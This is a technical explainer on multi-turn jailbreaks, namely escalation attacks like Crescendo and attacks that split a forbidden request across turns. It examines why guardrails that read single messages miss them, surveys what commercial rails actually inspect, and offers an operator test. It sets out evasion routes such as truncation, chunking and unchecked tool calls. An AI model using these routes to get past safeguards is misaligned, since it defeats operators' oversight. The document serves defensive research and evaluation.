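# Multi-turn jailbreaks against guardrails that inspect single messages

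## Guardrails, conversations and harm that no single message shows

A jailbreak is an attempt to make an AI assistant produce something that its developer or operator has forbidden. Many jailbreaks fit into one message, but a multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attempt over a conversation in which each message can look harmless. A common safeguard checks messages one at a time, so it can pass every message in a conversation whose outcome breaks the rules.

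A guardrail, or rail, is a check outside the main model that can block or alter what goes into or comes out of it. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, part of the manual for a toolkit of such checks, distinguishes input rails, which run when a user's message arrives, from output rails, which run when the model has produced a reply. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* makes the same distinction between input guardrails, which stop disallowed requests before the main model runs, and output guardrails, which validate or redact the final output before it leaves the system.

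### What the model receives and what the guardrail receives

A turn is one user message together with the assistant's reply to it. The model usually keeps no memory between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an interface that is stateless by default, so the application sends the full conversation history with each request. *Defensive M2S* (2026) represents a conversation as a series of pairs $(u_1, a_1), \dots, (u_n, a_n)$, where $u_i$ is a user message and $a_i$ is the reply. When the model writes $a_3$, its input includes $u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2$ and $u_3$.

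Providers also offer to store the conversation history. With Anthropic's beta option, later requests carry only the new messages, and OpenAI lets an application refer to a stored conversation or a previous response. The model still works from the earlier text, and OpenAI still bills all of it as input. But a guardrail that inspects requests on their way to the provider may find only the newest message in them, unless the operator fetches the rest.

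A guardrail is a separate program, and its builder does not have to give it the full list of messages that the model receives. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Flows* shows input rails running on the input text and output rails on the output text. In one NVIDIA example, the prompt for an output check contains the model's reply and a yes-or-no question about whether that reply is illegal, unethical or harmful, but not the user's request. OpenAI's *Guardrails* instead describes an input guardrail that receives the same input as the agent it protects, so how much of the conversation it can check depends on how much the application passes along.

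A message-level guardrail bases its verdict on the current message alone, while a conversation-level guardrail also uses earlier turns. Conversation-level guardrails often read the whole prefix, meaning everything in the conversation up to and including the current message.

An operator's choice of classifier does not determine whether the guardrail reads single messages or whole conversations. *TRACE* (2026) says that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scores individual messages as released. The same paper makes it a conversation-level guardrail without retraining, by giving it the full conversation and asking for a verdict on the last message in light of the rest. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes Llama Guard as classifying messages within a multi-turn chat template, and adds that several deployed moderation systems now read conversation context.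 Both descriptions can be true, because a classifier can label one message while its template can include others.

### View, cadence, score and threshold

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes monitors for AI agents in terms that also cover all these arrangements, because a chat guardrail has the same parts. A monitor has a view, which is the part of the conversation it reads; a cadence, which determines the messages at which it runs; and a scoring function, which turns the view into a number for how suspicious it looks. The operator adds a threshold $\theta$, and the guardrail raises a flag when the score reaches it.

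Let $m_1, \dots, m_t$ be the messages so far, from both sides. A message-level guardrail has the view $\{m_t\}$, and one that rereads everything has the view $\{m_1, \dots, m_t\}$. If $\sigma_t$ is the score at message $t$, the guardrail first flags the conversation at

$$t^*(\theta) = \min\{t : \sigma_t \ge \theta\},$$

where $t$ runs only over the messages at which the guardrail operates, and $t^*$ is infinite if no score reaches the threshold. Suppose four successive replies score 2, 3, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale. A threshold of 7 produces a flag at the third reply and a threshold of 9 at the fourth, while a threshold of 10 lets the conversation through.

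Each of these choices can fail independently. A guardrail that runs only on user messages cannot flag a reply, even one with an obvious violation. One that runs only after the conversation has ended cannot block anything, even with a complete view and a good scoring function. A better classifier would fix neither problem. A guardrail with a narrow view can still be conversation-level. If it reads only the newest message but carries forward a running score from earlier turns, its verdict depends on those turns too.

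### Recall, false positives and attack success

Suppose that an operator runs a guardrail over 1,100 recorded conversations whose character is already known, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful conversations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the guardrail flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. If the items are conversations, the rate is 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The rate can be much lower if the items are replies. For example, if every harmless conversation has ten replies and each of the 50 flagged conversations has one flagged reply, the rate is 50 of 10,000, or 0.5%. Because the same guardrail can have either rate, a false-positive rate means little unless its author says what the items are.

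The share of flags that are correct depends on how common harmful conversations are, unlike recall and the false-positive rate. In the table, 80 of 130 flags are correct, about 62%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, fewer than 2% would be correct in live traffic with one harmful conversation per thousand. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid F1, a popular summary score, and instead report recall when a monitor may flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

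Attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtained a harmful answer. It measures the whole system, including the model. Suppose that each of the 100 harmful conversations above had a different goal, that the guardrail blocked the 80 flagged ones in time, and that the model refused in 8 of the remaining 20. The attack then succeeded for 12 goals, a rate of 12%, although the guardrail missed 20 conversations. The attack success rate can therefore be low even when the guardrail is weak, because the model refuses some of the requests that the guardrail misses. The table counts refused attempts as harmful conversations, but not every study does. Pramod and colleagues count a flag on a conversation as a false positive when the agent refuses at the first harmful step.

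### Escalation

For example, an online shop might let its assistant grant discounts of up to 10%. A customer asks about a discount on a first order, and the assistant offers 5%. The customer mentions that the order is large, and the assistant raises the offer to 8%. The customer asks for another small increase, and the assistant grants 12%.

No message from the customer names a forbidden figure. The last one asks for a small change to a figure in an earlier reply, so an input rail that reads only that message has little information with which to detect the problem. An output rail can detect it without seeing the rest of the conversation, by comparing the 12% offered in the final reply with the 10% limit.

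In an escalation attack, a conversation moves by small steps to a reply that breaks the rules even when read alone. Crescendo, a published attack of this kind, builds on the model's own earlier replies. Russinovich and Salem (2025) wrote in *Crescendo* that they knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks other than output filters. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argued in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that output filters should help because gradual escalation still aims to make the model produce an impermissible output, which such a filter can more easily block. They based this argument on the structure of the attack and did not measure how many escalation attacks an output filter stops.

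*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same structure to score conversations. It tests chat models with 4,053 dialogues of three to ten turns, using seven attack methods, including a gradual shift from harmless topics to harmful ones. Judges score every reply from 1 to 10, and the lowest score becomes the score of the dialogue, on the grounds that one compromised reply can undermine all the rest. This is sensible for escalation, because an escalating conversation has a worst reply.

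The output rail might catch the violation here, but only if it runs on replies, its scoring function recognises the violation, and the text of the reply contains the violation. If the shop assistant had answered only that it had applied the customer's request, the reply would contain no percentage to check, so a message-level rail would pass it and the customer would still pay 12% less.

### Splitting

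Unlike the shop's rule, which covers what a reply offers, some rules cover what the user has obtained by the end of the conversation, and these fail differently.

In a splitting attack, someone divides a harmful request so that no single message or reply breaks the rules. Researchers usually call this decomposition. For example, suppose an assistant at a building's front desk knows the six-digit door code and must not reveal it. A visitor asks for one digit per message, and the assistant gives it. After six replies the visitor can open the door, although no single reply contained the code. The same attack works on the shop if its assistant gives out three 5% vouchers in separate replies and the checkout accepts them together.

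Pramod and colleagues state the pattern formally. Let $h$ be the harmful goal and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ the requests. Then

$$\bigcup_{i=1}^{k} q_i \models h \qquad\text{and}\qquad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The sign $\models$ here means "achieves". The requests together achieve the goal, and none achieves it alone. In the door code example, $k$ is 6. In the opposite case, which the same paper calls direct harm, a single message achieves $h$ on its own. Guardrails for single prompts were developed for that case.

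The condition on requests alone does not distinguish the two patterns. The discount conversation also satisfies it, because no message from the customer secures the 12% discount without the others. In escalation, however, at least one reply $a_i$ achieves the harm alone, while in perfect splitting no reply does. Perfect splitting therefore requires the second condition to hold for the replies $a_1, \dots, a_k$ too.

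How little each piece gives away can be put in numbers. Glukhov and colleagues object that attack success rate, as evaluators normally compute it, counts only explicitly impermissible outputs and so misses users who assemble an answer from permitted ones. They propose to measure leakage instead:

$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before and after the exchange. Apply this to the door code, with logarithms to base 10. A visitor who knows nothing gives the right code a probability of one in a million. One digit raises that to one in 100,000, a leakage of 0.00001. Six digits raise it to certainty, a leakage of 6. Six single digits, each measured as though the others did not exist, add up to 0.00006, which is a hundred-thousandth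 of what the visitor has in fact learned.

### Why a message-level rail cannot catch perfect splitting

An operator might respond to the door-code attack with a stricter output rail that blocks any reply containing a digit. This would stop the visitor, but it would also prevent the assistant from giving opening hours, room numbers and prices. The rail would block a whole class of ordinary replies, including some that the attack used, without detecting the attack itself.

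*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the general argument, modelling a filter as a function with a set $P$ of permissible strings. The filter passes strings in $P$ unchanged and replaces any other string with one in $P$. This guarantees that each output is in $P$, but guarantees nothing about what a user builds from several outputs. Letters and other small units have to be in $P$ for the model to be useful, and almost every forbidden text consists of such units. Input rails help little, because a request that leads to a permissible reply is normally permissible too.

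The reply "7" may be the fourth digit of a door code or the number of days in a week. A message-level rail receives only the string "7", so its verdict is the same in both conversations. If every reply in a split attack could equally have come from a harmless conversation of the same length, the rail flags attacks as often as it flags harmless conversations. Its recall then equals its false-positive rate, and more training on single messages cannot change that. A message-level output rail may therefore catch escalation, but it cannot distinguish a perfectly split attack from a harmless conversation.

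The argument does not apply to a guardrail that reads the prefix. By the sixth turn, the prefix of the door-code conversation contains all six digits and the questions that produced them. Glukhov and colleagues made their argument about pieces obtained in separate contexts, where a check on one conversation would not cover them all. When the pieces are all in one conversation, a guardrail that reads the prefix has access to them, but whether a given detector uses them has to be tested.

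The 2023 paper acknowledges that splitting also requires the user to know how the pieces fit together and what to ask for to get them. Someone who collects a secret text letter by letter learns nothing new if they had to know the text to choose the letters. The door code is an easy case because everyone knows that a code has a first digit, a second digit and so on. A user may not know the structure of a technical procedure, so the paper calls for assessing the practical risk case by case.

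Most splits in practice are imperfect, and message-level rails do catch some of them. In a 2024 experiment by Glukhov and colleagues, an attacking model divided hazardous multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry into innocuous-looking sub-questions. The researchers chose questions that Llama Guard 3 flags as unsafe and used the same classifier to filter the target model's inputs and outputs. An attack typically took six interactions, and the filters raised between 0.03 and 0.34 flags per attack, depending on the attacking model and the subject. PAIR, a conventional jailbreak method that searches for one effective prompt, drew more flags for every combination of attacking model and subject, from 0.13 to 2.07 per attack, though the low end shows that attacks without splitting can also draw few flags. The divided questions leaked more information than PAIR on average in all four comparisons,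 and three of these differences were statistically significant.

Pramod and colleagues test more cleanly whether a monitor does better when it sees more of the conversation. They took 582 harmful tasks for AI agents and split each into three to thirteen requests. One monitor read only the assistant's current message, and a second read the whole conversation so far. Both ran at the same points, used the same underlying model and judged the assistant's current action. With at most 10% of harmless conversations flagged, recall was 0.78 for the first monitor and 0.94 for the second. A third monitor, which read the conversation so far and judged the intent of the tasks taken together, reached 0.96.

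A recall of 0.78 is far above what perfect splitting would allow, probably because the agent in the data often takes a concretely harmful action several requests before the last one, and a single message is then enough to show it. A language model also wrote the conversations, and nobody adjusted the pieces to get past a monitor. The authors say that their results do not establish robustness against an intentional adversary. The closer an attacker comes to a perfect split, the closer the narrow monitor's recall must fall to its false-positive rate. This limit does not apply to the wide monitor, because the prefix still holds every piece.

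## Find out what the guardrail reads

An installed guardrail may read only one message at a time, so an operator should find out how much of the conversation it reads before comparing classifiers or setting thresholds. Product documentation gives part of the answer. The rest depends on the operator's own code, so the operator also has to look at the text that reaches the guardrail and run a short test.

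### Six possible views

Most guardrails have one of six views. In the door-code conversation, each view would contain something different after the sixth reply:

- The newest user message contains a request for the sixth digit.
- The newest reply contains one digit, with no sign of what it belongs to.
- The newest message and reply together contain the request and the digit. That is enough to enforce a rule against giving out any part of the code, but it does not show that the visitor now has all six digits.
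- The last few turns contain as many digits as the window has turns, so a window of three turns holds three digits. If the visitor asks two unrelated questions between requests, it holds one.
- The full prefix contains all six requests and all six digits. An exchange classifier, which judges a reply together with the conversation that led to it, has this view.
- A summary contains whatever the summariser kept. "The visitor asked about access to the building" would be accurate and useless.

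Guardrails that see the same messages can still differ in what they judge. One may judge the whole conversation, another may judge the newest message in light of the rest, and a third may judge each message separately, so it cannot put the digits together even though it reads every message.

Lakera, which sells a guardrail service, documents a version of the second arrangement. Its service screens the last interaction in the list of messages and uses the earlier ones as context, on the assumption that previous calls have screened them. An application that calls the service only once, at the end of a conversation, therefore leaves the earlier interactions unscreened.

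### Default views in current products

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for building rails, has self-check rails that use a language model to answer a yes-or-no question about a message. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* gives two example prompts for the input rail. Both contain the user's current message and nothing else from the conversation, so an operator who copies either one gets a rail that inspects single messages. For the output rail, the short example contains only the reply, while the longer one adds the user's message. NVIDIA offers these examples as starting points, and the toolkit raises an error if the operator defines no prompt.

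The operator can let the guardrail read more of the conversation by editing its prompt. NVIDIA's *Prompt Configuration* lists a variable called `history` that inserts the conversation, along with filters for it. One filter formats the conversation as alternating user and assistant lines. Another, `first_turns(n)`, keeps only the first $n$ turns, so a guardrail that used it to save space would lose the newest ones. An older edition of NVIDIA's *Configuration Structure* includes `history` among the prompt variables, but the newer edition lists only the user's message, the reply, context supplied with the request and retrieved documents. Users of the newer platform would need to confirm that `history` still works there.

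NeMo's dialogue flows add a different kind of control by matching the user's message to an intent, predicting the next step and then producing the reply. NVIDIA's published prompt for the intent-matching step gives the model a conversation between an assistant and a user. But Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* that intent matching is part of the toolkit's topical guardrails, not its safety guardrails. A flow can keep the shop assistant on the topic of orders without checking whether the discount has passed 10%.

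Llama Guard 4 is Meta's 12-billion-parameter safety classifier. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has room for a multi-turn conversation, and Meta's worked example contains two questions and two answers. The template's instructions limit the assessment to "ONLY THE LAST" message from the user or the assistant. The prompt must include the user's message when the classifier checks a reply, but must leave out the reply when it checks the user's message. Llama Guard 4 can therefore serve as a conversation-level guardrail, but a flag always concerns the newest message. Meta's document gives no maximum length. PromptLayer's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a third-party listing, gives a context window of 163,800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

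Pramod and colleagues group Llama Guard 4 with Qwen3Guard, a similar model from the Qwen team, as classifiers that read a policy and answer safe or unsafe. This description doesn't specify which messages Qwen3Guard reads by default or how long its input can be. An operator should check the files that come with the model for both. The chat template determines which messages enter the prompt and which one the verdict applies to, and the configuration file gives the context length.

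Azure AI Content Safety consists of several services with separate limits. According to Microsoft's *Text Operations*, the Analyze Text service takes a single text of at most 10,000 characters and checks it for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Prompt Shields, which looks for attacks on the model, accepts a prompt of up to 10,000 characters and up to five documents totaling another 10,000 characters, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*. The guardrails in Microsoft Foundry, a platform for running models and agents, use the same family of classifiers. Microsoft defines the guardrails' user-input check as covering the prompt sent to a model or agent. This definition doesn't specify whether earlier turns count as part of the prompt.

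By default, a guardrail on a call to Converse, Amazon Bedrock's chat interface, checks everything in the messages, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. If the developer marks any block of content for checking, the guardrail skips the unmarked blocks. AWS presents this as a way to check only the most recent message. It does not explain whether the guardrail judges the messages together or one by one, so a guardrail that checks everything may still miss an attack split across messages.

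Bedrock also lets an application call the guardrail without calling a model. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes an interface that checks only the text in the request, which the application labels as input or output. AWS's *Concepts* describes a newer interface that accepts a sequence of system, user and assistant messages. This interface returns scores but doesn't block anything, so the application has to act on the scores.

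What OpenAI's moderation endpoint reads also depends on what the caller sends. OpenAI's *Moderations* describes it as classifying the text or images in the request. LiteLLM, a proxy that puts many providers behind one interface, lists the accepted forms as a string, an array of strings or an array of multimodal objects. To get one verdict on a conversation, the application has to join the turns into one string. CloudPrice, another third-party listing, reports that the moderation model has a context window of 33,000 tokens. OpenAI also returns moderation scores for the model's input and output within an ordinary generation request, but whether "input" covers earlier turns would need to be tested.

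The table is current as of October 2026, but the Azure limits come from 2024 documentation and may have changed. The AWS rows are based on documentation for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, and AWS warns that capabilities may vary by region.

| Guardrail | Default view | How to change it | Maximum input | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo self-check input | Newest user message, if the operator copies the examples | Add `history` to the prompt | 16,000 characters per prompt, adjustable | Whether the newer platform supports `history` |
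| NeMo self-check output | Newest reply; the longer example adds the user's message | Add `history` to the prompt | 16,000 characters per prompt, adjustable | Whether the newer platform supports `history` |
| Llama Guard 4 | The conversation in its prompt, with a verdict on the last message | Change what the application puts in the prompt | 163,800 tokens, according to PromptLayer | Meta's own figure |
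| Qwen3Guard | Depends on the model's chat template | Change the messages or the template | In the model's configuration file | Default view and length, until the operator checks the files |
| Azure Analyze Text | One text | Join turns before sending | 10,000 characters | Current limit |
| Azure Prompt Shields | One prompt, plus optional documents | Join turns before sending | 10,000 characters, plus 10,000 for documents | Current limit |
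| Microsoft Foundry guardrails | User input and final output | Add tool checks, for agents only | Depends on the underlying service | Whether user input includes earlier turns |
| Bedrock, through Converse | All messages and the reply | Mark blocks to narrow it | See ApplyGuardrail | Joint or separate judgement; system prompts; word filters |
| Bedrock ApplyGuardrail | The text in the request | Send more text | 25,000 characters, according to an outside developer | AWS's own figure |
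| OpenAI moderation endpoint | The text or images in the request | Join turns before sending | 33,000 tokens, according to CloudPrice | Coverage of earlier turns in generation requests |

### What the surrounding code passes on

The code that calls a guard model determines how much the model reads, up to the limit its template sets. That code often passes on much less than the template allows. For instance, a wrapper for Llama Guard may accept only one user message and one reply, which leaves the multi-turn template unused.

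*Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a bug report by abhisekmazumdar for the Drupal content management system, describes two guardrail plugins, one for text patterns and one for permitted topics. Both receive the full chat history but check only the last message. The report proposes scanning every user message individually, which would catch a violation in an earlier message but would still miss one that appears only when several messages are read together.

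Developers sometimes limit what a guardrail reads on purpose. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has an option that marks only the latest user message for Bedrock's guardrail. Its documentation recommends the option for better performance and lower costs in multi-turn conversations, where reading the earlier messages matters. With the option on, a guardrail that reads every message by default reads only one, even though its own settings haven't changed. LangChain, another toolkit, provides an Azure check for copyrighted material that screens the latest user message and the latest reply.

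### Conversations that exceed the limit

A guardrail set up to read the full prefix may lose part of it as the conversation grows. NeMo limits prompts to 16,000 characters by default, and NVIDIA explains that the toolkit removes older turns from a longer prompt until it fits. If each turn takes 1,600 characters, fewer than ten fit, because the rail's own instructions also count toward the limit. The rail still returns an ordinary verdict on the shortened conversation, so an operator who looks only at verdicts can't tell that turns are missing.

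Dropping the oldest turns only slightly weakens a guardrail against escalation, because the violation appears in a late reply. But when an attacker splits a request across several turns, dropping old turns can remove the first pieces before the last ones arrive. A long stretch of harmless conversation between the pieces can cause this even if nobody planned it.

Other software cuts up the text instead. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* describes how the proxy splits a long prompt at Azure's 10,000-character limit and submits each chunk separately. A 24,000-character conversation becomes three chunks. If three digits of the door code are in the first chunk and three in the last, Azure receives all six digits but never checks them together. Chunking therefore has the same weakness as inspecting single messages, except that the pieces are larger.

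An explicit error is easier to handle. In *feat(guardrails): chunk large Bedrock guardrail requests to avoid 429*, a closed proposal to change LiteLLM, giulio-leone reports that Bedrock's ApplyGuardrail returns an error when a call exceeds 25,000 characters. AWS has not confirmed this limit, and its *Quotas* page for the newer interface lists a limit on requests per minute but none on text length. The operator also has to check how the application handles this error, because an application that treats a failed check as a pass will let long conversations through unchecked.

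Documented limits can be wrong. J C (2025), in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, tested an Azure service that checks whether an answer agrees with its sources. Microsoft's documented limit was 7,500 characters. The service returned the expected detection with 750 characters but "false" with 751. It returned an error about length only with 7,501. This is one user's report about a different kind of check, but it is a good reason to test long inputs.

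With streaming, a guardrail can end up inspecting less than a full reply at a time. When an operator turns on streaming for NeMo's output rails, the rails process the reply in chunks of 200 tokens by default and carry over 50 tokens from the previous chunk. The default settings also send each chunk to the user before the rails have checked it.

### Missing tool results and system text

An assistant that can call tools also produces and receives text outside the visible chat. If the shop assistant grants the 12% discount by calling a pricing tool with the number 12, the violation is in the tool call and might not appear in any reply. Bedrock's guardrail on a Converse call does not evaluate tool-call arguments, tool results or tool descriptions, so it would not check the 12 in that call even if it read every chat message.

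Other products can inspect tool use if the operator configures them to. agentgateway, which can place a Bedrock guardrail in front of models from other providers, reads the system prompt and ordinary messages by default but needs an extra setting to read tool calls. NeMo's older configuration manual describes separate rails for tool calls and tool results, but the newer one lists only input and output rails.

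In Foundry, tool checks apply only to agents, and Microsoft labels them a preview. They support eight tools, including Azure Functions and Bing Grounding, and have no effect on any others. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model, so the agent may not use the guardrail an operator configured for the model.

System text matters because it often contains the rule. If the 10% limit appears only in the system prompt, a guardrail that doesn't receive that prompt can't tell that 12% exceeds the limit. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether guardrails evaluate system prompts: one passage includes them in the text evaluated, while another states that the guardrail ignores a system prompt unless the developer marks it.

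Joining the turns into one text lets a guardrail inspect them together, but can obscure who said what. Microsoft says Foundry's guardrails perform better when they can distinguish system text, user input and the assistant's output. If a service has only a single text field, an operator who joins turns should at least label each line with its speaker.

### Check the view with a harmless phrase

The following check takes one rail at a time and needs no harmful text.

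1. Log the exact text that the application sends to the guardrail, at the last point before it leaves the application. In NeMo, `info.llm_calls[0].prompt` holds the text of the first model call, and a tracing option records prompts and replies. Such logs contain users' messages, so they need protection.

2. Choose two harmless words that rarely occur together, such as "purple" and "teapot", and add a rule that forbids any conversation containing both. For a language-model judge, write the rule into its prompt. For Llama Guard 4, add it as a custom category. A pattern filter needs a pattern that allows other text and line breaks between the words.

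3. Send four prepared conversations, each as a complete history in one request, so that a flag on an early message does not end the test. The first contains neither word. The second has both words in the newest user message, and the third has both in an earlier user message. The fourth has one word in an earlier message and the other in the newest.

4. Compare the verdicts, and repeat each conversation a few times if a language model produces them.

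The first conversation must pass and the second must draw a flag, or the test itself is faulty. A NeMo self-check that uses a reasoning model can fail in this way: if the model spends its whole token allowance on reasoning, the rail receives no verdict and blocks the message, whatever it contains. The other two conversations distinguish the possible arrangements:

| Both words in an earlier message | One word in each message | Likely arrangement |
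|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The guardrail reads only the newest message, or ignores the context it receives |
| Flag | Pass | It reads earlier messages but judges each one alone |
| Pass | Flag | It judges the newest message in light of earlier ones |
| Flag | Flag | It judges the conversation as a whole |

The log shows which of the two explanations in the first row is correct. If the earlier message is in the logged text, the guardrail received it but did not use it, and the operator should change the prompt or the classifier. If the message is missing, the fault is in the calling code.

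On Bedrock, the operator can also compare the number of guarded characters with the total, both of which AWS defines in *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage*. In AWS's playlist example, the guardrail's trace shows 39 guarded characters out of 72. The marked sentence, a request for a playlist, is 39 characters long, and the other 33 belong to an unmarked instruction that the guardrail skipped.

The test has to use the same filter that the operator relies on. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) demonstrates a simple NeMo rail that compares a text pattern with the user's prompt. A verdict from that rail doesn't show which text a self-check rail in the same configuration receives. AWS states that a Bedrock guardrail skips unmarked blocks entirely, but also that a word filter still checks them. A test with a word filter could therefore flag text that the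 content filter never reads. A denied topic, which the operator defines in a sentence, is a better choice on Bedrock. OpenAI's moderation endpoint has fixed categories, so the operator has to rely on the log for that service.

The operator can then move one of the words into an assistant reply, a tool result or the system prompt to find out which of these the guardrail reads. To find the effective length limit, the operator can put one word in the first message and the other in the newest, then add harmless turns between them until the flag disappears. If it disappears when the whole prompt grows from 15,000 to 17,000 characters, NeMo's default limit is the likely cause. A flag in any of these tests shows only that the guardrail received the text and can combine it. Recognising a harmful purpose in the same text is much harder than finding two words.

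## What multi-turn attack studies show about message-level rails

Since 2024, researchers have described multi-turn attacks that obtain harmful answers from well-known models for more than half of the goals tested. Most of these studies measured how often the model complied, either with no rail in place or with rails whose settings the researchers couldn't see, so their figures are not failure rates for message-level rails. A few also ran a guard model, a classifier such as Llama Guard that serves as a rail, but they rarely report how many harmless conversations it would flag.

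### Crescendo and the output filter

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, introduced Crescendo, the escalation attack that builds on the model's own replies. The authors, all at Microsoft, first tested it by hand on ten tasks against seven models: GPT-4 in ChatGPT, two versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 3, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. With up to four attempts per task, they succeeded in 69 of the 70 task-model combinations. Those models are now several generations old, so the total is mainly of historical interest, but two of the 69 cases still matter to an operator because a rail acted in them.

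Both cases involved Gemini Pro, with one task about an illegal drug and the other about a sexual scene. In each case, the model wrote the forbidden text, which then triggered a filter on the service's output. The researchers used Google's developer interface, which ran without the filter, to confirm that the model had complied. They counted both cases as successes because they were testing the model, but an operator whose filter withheld the text would count them as failed attacks.

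Google's checks on the user's messages, whatever they were, let both conversations reach the forbidden reply. The output filter then caught both replies, which fits Russinovich and Salem's view that such filters help against this kind of attack. But the filter did not act on the other eight Gemini Pro tasks, which included hate speech, self-harm and misinformation. Two out of ten is not a usable estimate of the filter's recall, because the sample is small and the filter may not have had rules against all ten tasks.

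The appendix better shows what an output rail could detect. The researchers automated Crescendo, ran it on 15 tasks and scored the replies with Microsoft's Azure content filter, which rates text from 0 to 7 in each of four harm categories. GPT-4's highest-scoring reply reached 4 or 5 on ten tasks, which concerned weapons, drugs, a toxin, self-harm, sex, violence, profanity and hate speech. On the other five tasks, four about misinformation and one about sexism, the highest score was between 0 and 3, although a GPT-4 judge gave the best replies at least 75 out of 100 for completing the task.

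The Azure filter has no category for misinformation, so it would not have flagged any even if it had read all the turns. The choice of filter matters for other harms too. Google's Perspective service, which scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and similar qualities, gave GPT-4's replies to the drug task at most 0.07, while a profane rant about inflation reached 0.85.

These scores are limited evidence about rails. Each is the highest score for its task, so in ten of the tasks a threshold of 4 would have caught at least one reply, but perhaps not every harmful one. The scores don't cover replies from harmless conversations, so the false-positive rate at that threshold is unknown.

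### How large Crescendo's advantage was

Russinovich and colleagues compared the automated Crescendo attack with four earlier methods on 50 tasks from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The USENIX Security Symposium version of the paper (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2025) reports an advantage of 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. These percentages match the gap in success rates divided by Crescendo's own rate, not the gap in percentage points. On GPT-4, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs and the earlier methods in 22.0% to 40.0%, a gap of 16 to 34 points. On Gemini Pro, Crescendo succeeded in 82.6% and the others in 24.0% to 42.4%, a gap of 40 to 59 points.

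The success rates also include runs in which the attack recovered from a blocked message. When the target model refused or a content filter acted, the program withdrew its last question and tried another, up to ten times per run. A rail that blocked a single message and let the conversation continue could therefore have worked as designed, and the attack could still have succeeded.

A small experiment in the same paper helps explain why an input rail has trouble with Crescendo. The researchers took a three-message conversation that led Llama 2 to use a swear word, and estimated the probability of compliance from how likely the reply was to begin with agreement. The estimate was 99.9% with all three messages and 17.3% without the first. It fell below 1% when the researchers reworded the last message to state the request explicitly instead of referring back to the model's reply. In this example,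 the attack failed with the wording that would have given a message-level rail the most information. The experiment covers one conversation about profanity on one model, so other attacks may depend less on earlier replies.

### Human attackers without a rail

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks by people instead of a program. Experienced testers used an ordinary chat window to try to elicit each of 240 harmful behaviours taken from HarmBench, another public test collection. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that tests models commercially.

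The first tester had 30 minutes per behaviour. If that person succeeded only partially, a second tester started from scratch with another 30 minutes. A reviewer checked each claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried. A second reviewer checked the third tester's result, and GPT-4o finally checked everything the reviewers had approved. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

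The researchers tested four defences, all built on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. They ran six automated single-turn attacks against three of them and counted a defence as broken on a behaviour if any of the six succeeded. The fourth, Cygnet, was a closed product, so they could only quote its developers' results.

| Defence | Success rate, people | Success rate, six automated attacks together | Difference in points |
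|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RR, which alters the model's internal representations | 51.7% | 8.3% | 43.4 |
| LAT, adversarial training on internal representations | 75.4% | 10.0% | 65.4 |
| DeRTa, which trains the model to refuse partway through a reply | 87.9% | 68.3% | 19.6 |
| Cygnet, which also alters internal representations | 70.4% | 0%, according to its developers | Not comparable |

The four defences that Li and colleagues tested all change how the model itself behaves. They added no guard models, perplexity filters (which look for unnatural text) or other guardrails. Their study shows that training which stops automated single-turn attacks may not stop a person who attacks over several turns, but it doesn't measure how many of the attack conversations a rail would have let through.

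The comparison between human testers and automated attacks also can't isolate the effect of having several turns. Of the successful HarmBench attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn, but the testers could use as many as they liked, and no group was limited to one. Unlike the automated attacks, the testers also had a time limit instead of a limit on steps or computing power, and they could choose among three settings for how random the model's replies were. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison and suggest limiting testers to one turn as future work.

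### The MHJ conversations

The study's successful conversations became the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) dataset, which contains 537 conversations and 2,912 user messages, or about 5.4 per conversation. Researchers have since used MHJ to test guard models, but two features of the dataset limit what those tests can show.

Many of the conversations in Li and colleagues' study would not need a conversation-level guardrail. Testers labelled each success with its main tactic, choosing from seven. Only one tactic, "Hidden Intention Streamline", consists of turns that look harmless alone but add up to a harmful request. The others include direct requests, fictional or urgent framing, and obfuscation, which buries the harmful content among symbols or synonyms. A message-level rail might miss an obfuscated request because it fails to detect the harmful content in the message, and showing it the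 earlier turns might not help.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites MHJ, Crescendo and other attacks to support the claim that a detector must reason over the dialogue history. That follows for conversations with a hidden intention. But if the model happened to answer a direct request on the fourth turn, a rail could have detected the request from that message alone.

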